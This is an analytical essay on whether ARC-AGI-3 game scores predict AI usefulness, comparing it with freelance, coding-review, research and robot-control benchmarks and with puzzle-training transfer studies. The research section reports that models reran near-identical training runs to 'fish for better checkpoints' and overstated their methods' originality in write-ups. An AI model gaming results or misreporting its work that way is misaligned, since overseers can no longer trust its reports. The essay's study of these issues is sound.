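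### Efficiency as a formula

Chollet also gives a mathematical definition of intelligence, which averages over many tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two systems reach the same skill on a task, but one needed 100 units of knowledge and experience and the other needed 10,000, the first gets 100 times as much credit.

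Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test differs from the practice:

GD = H(test solution | practice solution) / H(test solution)

H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s given t. The practice solution is the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice, and the test solution is the shortest one that does well enough on the test. Suppose the test solution is 1,000 bits long. If turning the practice solution into it takes 50 extra bits, as with new levels of a familiar game, the difficulty is 50/1,000, or 0.05. If it takes 800 bits, the difficulty is 0.8.

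Nobody can apply this formula exactly, because no program can compute H for every possible input. Chollet lists the lack of a measure of generalisation difficulty as a weakness of the first ARC suite. ARC-AGI-3 instead counts the actions a player needs in a new game. This count captures the experience a model gains during the game but not the experience it gained in training, which for a frontier model is very large and of unknown size.

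Chollet also proposed measuring how much practice a program trained on one game needs to master a related one. A newer suite from Epoch AI measures a simpler kind of learning from practice by having models play the same board game ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over the ten games. Improving between games is a different ability from playing a new game well the first time, which ARC-AGI-3 measures.

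### Objections to the argument

Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning. The 2024 dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. Chollet presents his definition as useful for building tests, not as the only valid one. The objection still matters for predictions about work, because a model could pick up new rules quickly but lack the taste, background knowledge or persistence that a job requires.

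A second difficulty is that nobody outside an AI company can confirm that a task is new to its model. ARC Prize checks its games against each other and tries to avoid similarities with existing video games, but it can't check them against secret training data.

Defenders can reply that novelty is a matter of degree. Private games with unusual rules make it harder to reach a high score by training on similar games, and human players also have years of experience with other games. This reply is strongest when comparing two models with similar training. It is weaker when comparing models with people, since Chollet holds that two systems are only comparable if they start with similar built-in knowledge.

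Critics also object that small, closed puzzles leave out most of what people do. A game in ARC-AGI-3 takes a person a few minutes, involves no chance, and has a definite winning state, whereas a job can take weeks and have a vague goal that the client changes partway through. Defenders usually answer that intelligence tests for people also consist of small puzzles, yet predict success at school and at work. Chollet used this as supporting evidence that a program with human-level results on ARC could do a wide range of human tasks after seeing a few demonstrations.

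The link between puzzle scores and other work was established in people. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, where people who do well at running tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups too. These abilities go together in people because they use the same heart, lungs and muscles, but they can be separate in a machine, as in a car that is faster than any runner but can't do sit-ups. Showing that puzzle scores predict other work in machines therefore requires separate evidence, and there was none in 2019, when no program came close to solving ARC. Chollet acknowledged this, calling his claims "highly speculative" and comparing them to Newell's failed hopes for chess.

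### Why Astra's score is progress but not proof

When GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, ARC Prize called it "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra was a general intelligence. The foundation had already said at the benchmark's launch that a full score would not prove general intelligence.

The two statements are also consistent. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, one clear failure is enough to show that a model falls short, but success on 55 games can't show that it would succeed at everything else. The scores below 1% in March were such a failure. Astra's score removed it, which is progress, but the games didn't test its ability to acquire other skills.

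How strongly passing a puzzle or game test suggests general capability depends on how many narrower models would also pass. Suppose every generally capable model would pass, and so would 30% of the models that are good at such games but not much else. Passing then multiplies the odds that a model is generally capable by 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. If the odds were 1 to 10 before the test, they are 1 to 3 after it. The more a developer has prepared a model for the test, the higher that 30% becomes and the weaker the evidence from a pass.

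The complaint that critics keep moving the goalposts is much older than ARC. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a machine managed something new, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the engineers who wrote it. This argument is convincing for Deep Blue but less so for Astra, which had to work out the rules of hidden games by itself, unless its developer had trained it on very similar games.

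### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index comes much closer to paid work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

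The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects in October 2025, or about 6 of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Converted to odds, the best score rose about 27-fold in a little over a year, while the best standard-harness score on ARC-AGI-3 rose more than 800-fold in under eight months. A forecaster who assumed that freelance scores would rise as fast as game scores would have greatly overestimated them.

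Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to human work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average. That gives Astra results on three very different tests:

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-6 Astra |
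| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Games finished, weighted by efficiency against human players | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | The same | 62.7% |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | Points on a marking scheme | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects at least as good as a professional's | About 21% |

The gap between 65% and 21% may come largely from the scoring. If a freelance project had three independent requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all three in 27% of projects. With four requirements, it would succeed in 18%.

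The human baselines differ too. ARC-AGI-3 compares models with untrained members of the public, while the Remote Labor Index compares them with professionals. Most members of the public who took ARC-AGI-3 would probably also score close to zero on the index, because they can't produce a professional animation or building plans. A model can therefore match ordinary people on both tests while scoring very high on ARC-AGI-3 and very low on the index.

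These figures don't clearly show whether ARC-AGI-3 ranks models correctly for freelance work. Fable 5.2 scores higher than Astra on the Remote Labor Index and in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, where it leads 81.2% to 62.7%. But Astra leads by 2 points when each model's best listed ARC-AGI-3 result is used. Few models have been scored on both benchmarks, so the Remote Labor Index mainly shows that models can still differ widely in useful work when their game scores are all close to 100%.

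Hong and colleagues give three reasons why suite scores rise faster than economic impact. Suite makers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by human performance, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the test.

### Code that passes the tests

Easy grading can overstate usefulness even when the tasks come from real work. SWE-bench Verified uses real software repair tasks, but an automatic check decides whether a repair counts. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the suite's software projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI models. They decided whether they would accept each repair into the project without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

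The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had once accepted. They approved only 68%, so their decisions were strict or inconsistent. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24 points lower than the models' scores from the automatic check. About half of the AI repairs that passed the check would not have been accepted.

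Some of the rejected repairs did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A test that runs the program can't detect that kind of fault, but the next person to edit the code will notice it.

The 68% is based on 47 repairs, so its margin of error is about 13 points in either direction. An acceptance rate of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

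The gap between automatic scores and acceptance rates may be growing or constant. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores across all five models, but only 4.1 points a year more slowly (standard error 12.1) among the models that had set records. If the gap were constant, the trend in suite scores would still measure progress in useful work correctly, even though every score was too high.

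### Research without a known answer

Research lacks even a reliable check, because nobody knows the answer in advance. Epoch AI got around this by testing models against a discovery that people had already made but the models had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

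On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training slower, and at equal running time the figure was 15%. Fable 5 ended at about 2%, which is no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better result by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both models overstated how original and effective their methods were.

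Two newer models had probably read about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of it, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, which suggests that implementing an idea was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one. The test covers only one invention, so it can't show how well models do research in general.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another test, which used questions from two unpublished papers. It argues that most earlier evaluations covered only narrow research tasks whose results were easy to check. In this test, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each question, and each paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

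These failures are compatible with METR's finding that AI is probably speeding up progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate as about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If models do half of a project's work almost instantly and people do the rest at the usual pace, the project takes half as long, even though no model could have finished it alone.

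Astra's skill at games may transfer poorly to research because the feedback is different. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and the player sees it at once. A training experiment takes hours and its result depends partly on chance, so the researcher has to tell a real improvement from a lucky run. Sol and Fable 5 either failed to make this distinction or ignored it.

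### Steering a humanoid robot

Language models have done better than one might expect at controlling robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and loading a washing machine.

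The design is close to what Chollet asked for. A model gets five practice rounds per task and may keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It is then tested on ten new scenes with a different room, layout and task details, such as another melody. The score therefore depends on how much the model learned from a small, fixed amount of practice, although its earlier training remains unknown.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored rounds, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every round of playing the piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. All models could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package. If Astra also succeeded in every round of that task, these four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of the 60 rounds on the other six.

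Household chores were the hardest tasks. In 90 rounds with the dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. An average over the ten tasks doesn't show how much harder the chores were. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since adding three more kinds of laundry would have made every model's average much lower.

The robotics company Playground has tracked five task suites since January 2025, and its index also shows fast but uneven progress. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general language models ranked first and second in November, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. The best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the suites' tasks, up from 25% three months earlier.

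In autumn 2026, the models overtook specialised robot systems in the same months that they improved at puzzles and programming. This is some of the best evidence that their gains extended beyond those two areas, because getting better only at the kinds of problems in older suites should not have been enough to overtake the robot systems. The evidence would be stronger if it were known that the models' developers had not trained them for robot control.

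### Knowledge and exact checking

*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's April 2026 paper, offers an explanation for uneven results like these. It argues that reasoning models can automate any field if the model's training covered enough knowledge of the field and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. It therefore concludes that a model's ability to reason is tied to its knowledge, whereas a person's is not.

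The scores below 1% in March fit this claim, because the games were designed to require almost no acquired knowledge. Astra's September score fits it only if OpenAI had trained the model on many similar games, which would have given it knowledge of the field. Without that training, Astra reasoned well about something it knew very little about, and the claim is wrong as stated. ARC Prize leans toward this second explanation in its September report, which credits Astra with building working models of unfamiliar games without instructions.

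The games can't test the condition about exact feedback, because they provide it whenever a player finishes a level. The Remote Labor Index is more informative, because no program can decide whether a client would accept an animation, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Large gains were therefore possible without an exact check, though developers may have trained on the judgments of people or of other models instead.

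Other results suggest that models still benefit a lot when their work can be checked exactly. Epoch AI found the 2024 speed-up mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and the maintainers in METR's study often objected to qualities that no test measures. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues report that models are weaker at designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments than at coding. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as unsurprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks.

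The robot tests also show that an exact check is not enough for models to succeed. A simulator can check exactly whether a dish is in the rack, but the models still failed almost every time, perhaps because written text contains little about how to control a hand. The claim is easiest to defend if it means that knowledge and exact checks make progress faster. Results since April count against treating it as a limit on what models can do.

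### Training on puzzles and testing elsewhere

To find out whether practice at puzzles improves a model's other work, researchers have to train the model on puzzles and then test it on something else, because comparing scores can't show causation. Several groups did this in 2025, using reinforcement learning on small models.

In *Logic-RL*, Tian Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model then did better on problems from two American mathematics competitions, although this training included no mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Bo Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by having it play a tiny version of poker against itself, and its results also improved, by 8.6% on mathematics and 8.4% on general reasoning.

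*Enigmata*, by Jiangjie Chen and colleagues, trained models on 36 kinds of generated puzzles. A model with 32 billion parameters then scored 32.8% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.6% on ARC-AGI-2, so the benefit was limited even among puzzles. When the researchers added the puzzles to the training of a much larger model, it improved on competition mathematics and on GPQA's science questions.

These gains don't prove that the puzzles taught the models any mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues gave a mathematics model rewards at random. Its score on a set of competition problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. The training apparently brought out habits that the model already had. The effect was large in Qwen models and mostly absent in others, and the small models in *Logic-RL*, *SPIRAL* and *Enigmata* were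 all Qwen models. A convincing study of transfer would need a second group of models given the same amount of training with random rewards.

Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues trained models on 92,000 problems from six fields and compared how training in each field affected performance in the others. Mathematics, programming and science improved easily after training in other fields. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved much only after training on the same kind of problem. The likely reason is that models read a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, and almost any kind of practice helps them use it. If so, puzzle training brings out existing knowledge more than it creates a general ability.

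In 2010, Adrian Owen and colleagues published the equivalent experiment on people, in which 11,430 participants played computerised brain-training games for six weeks. The players improved at the games they practised, but there was no sign that the gains transferred to other mental tests, even closely related ones.

None of the 2025 experiments tested long projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, which their small models could hardly have attempted. An AI company could run that test by training one copy of a frontier model on ARC-style games and another copy for the same amount on something else, then giving both the same freelance projects.
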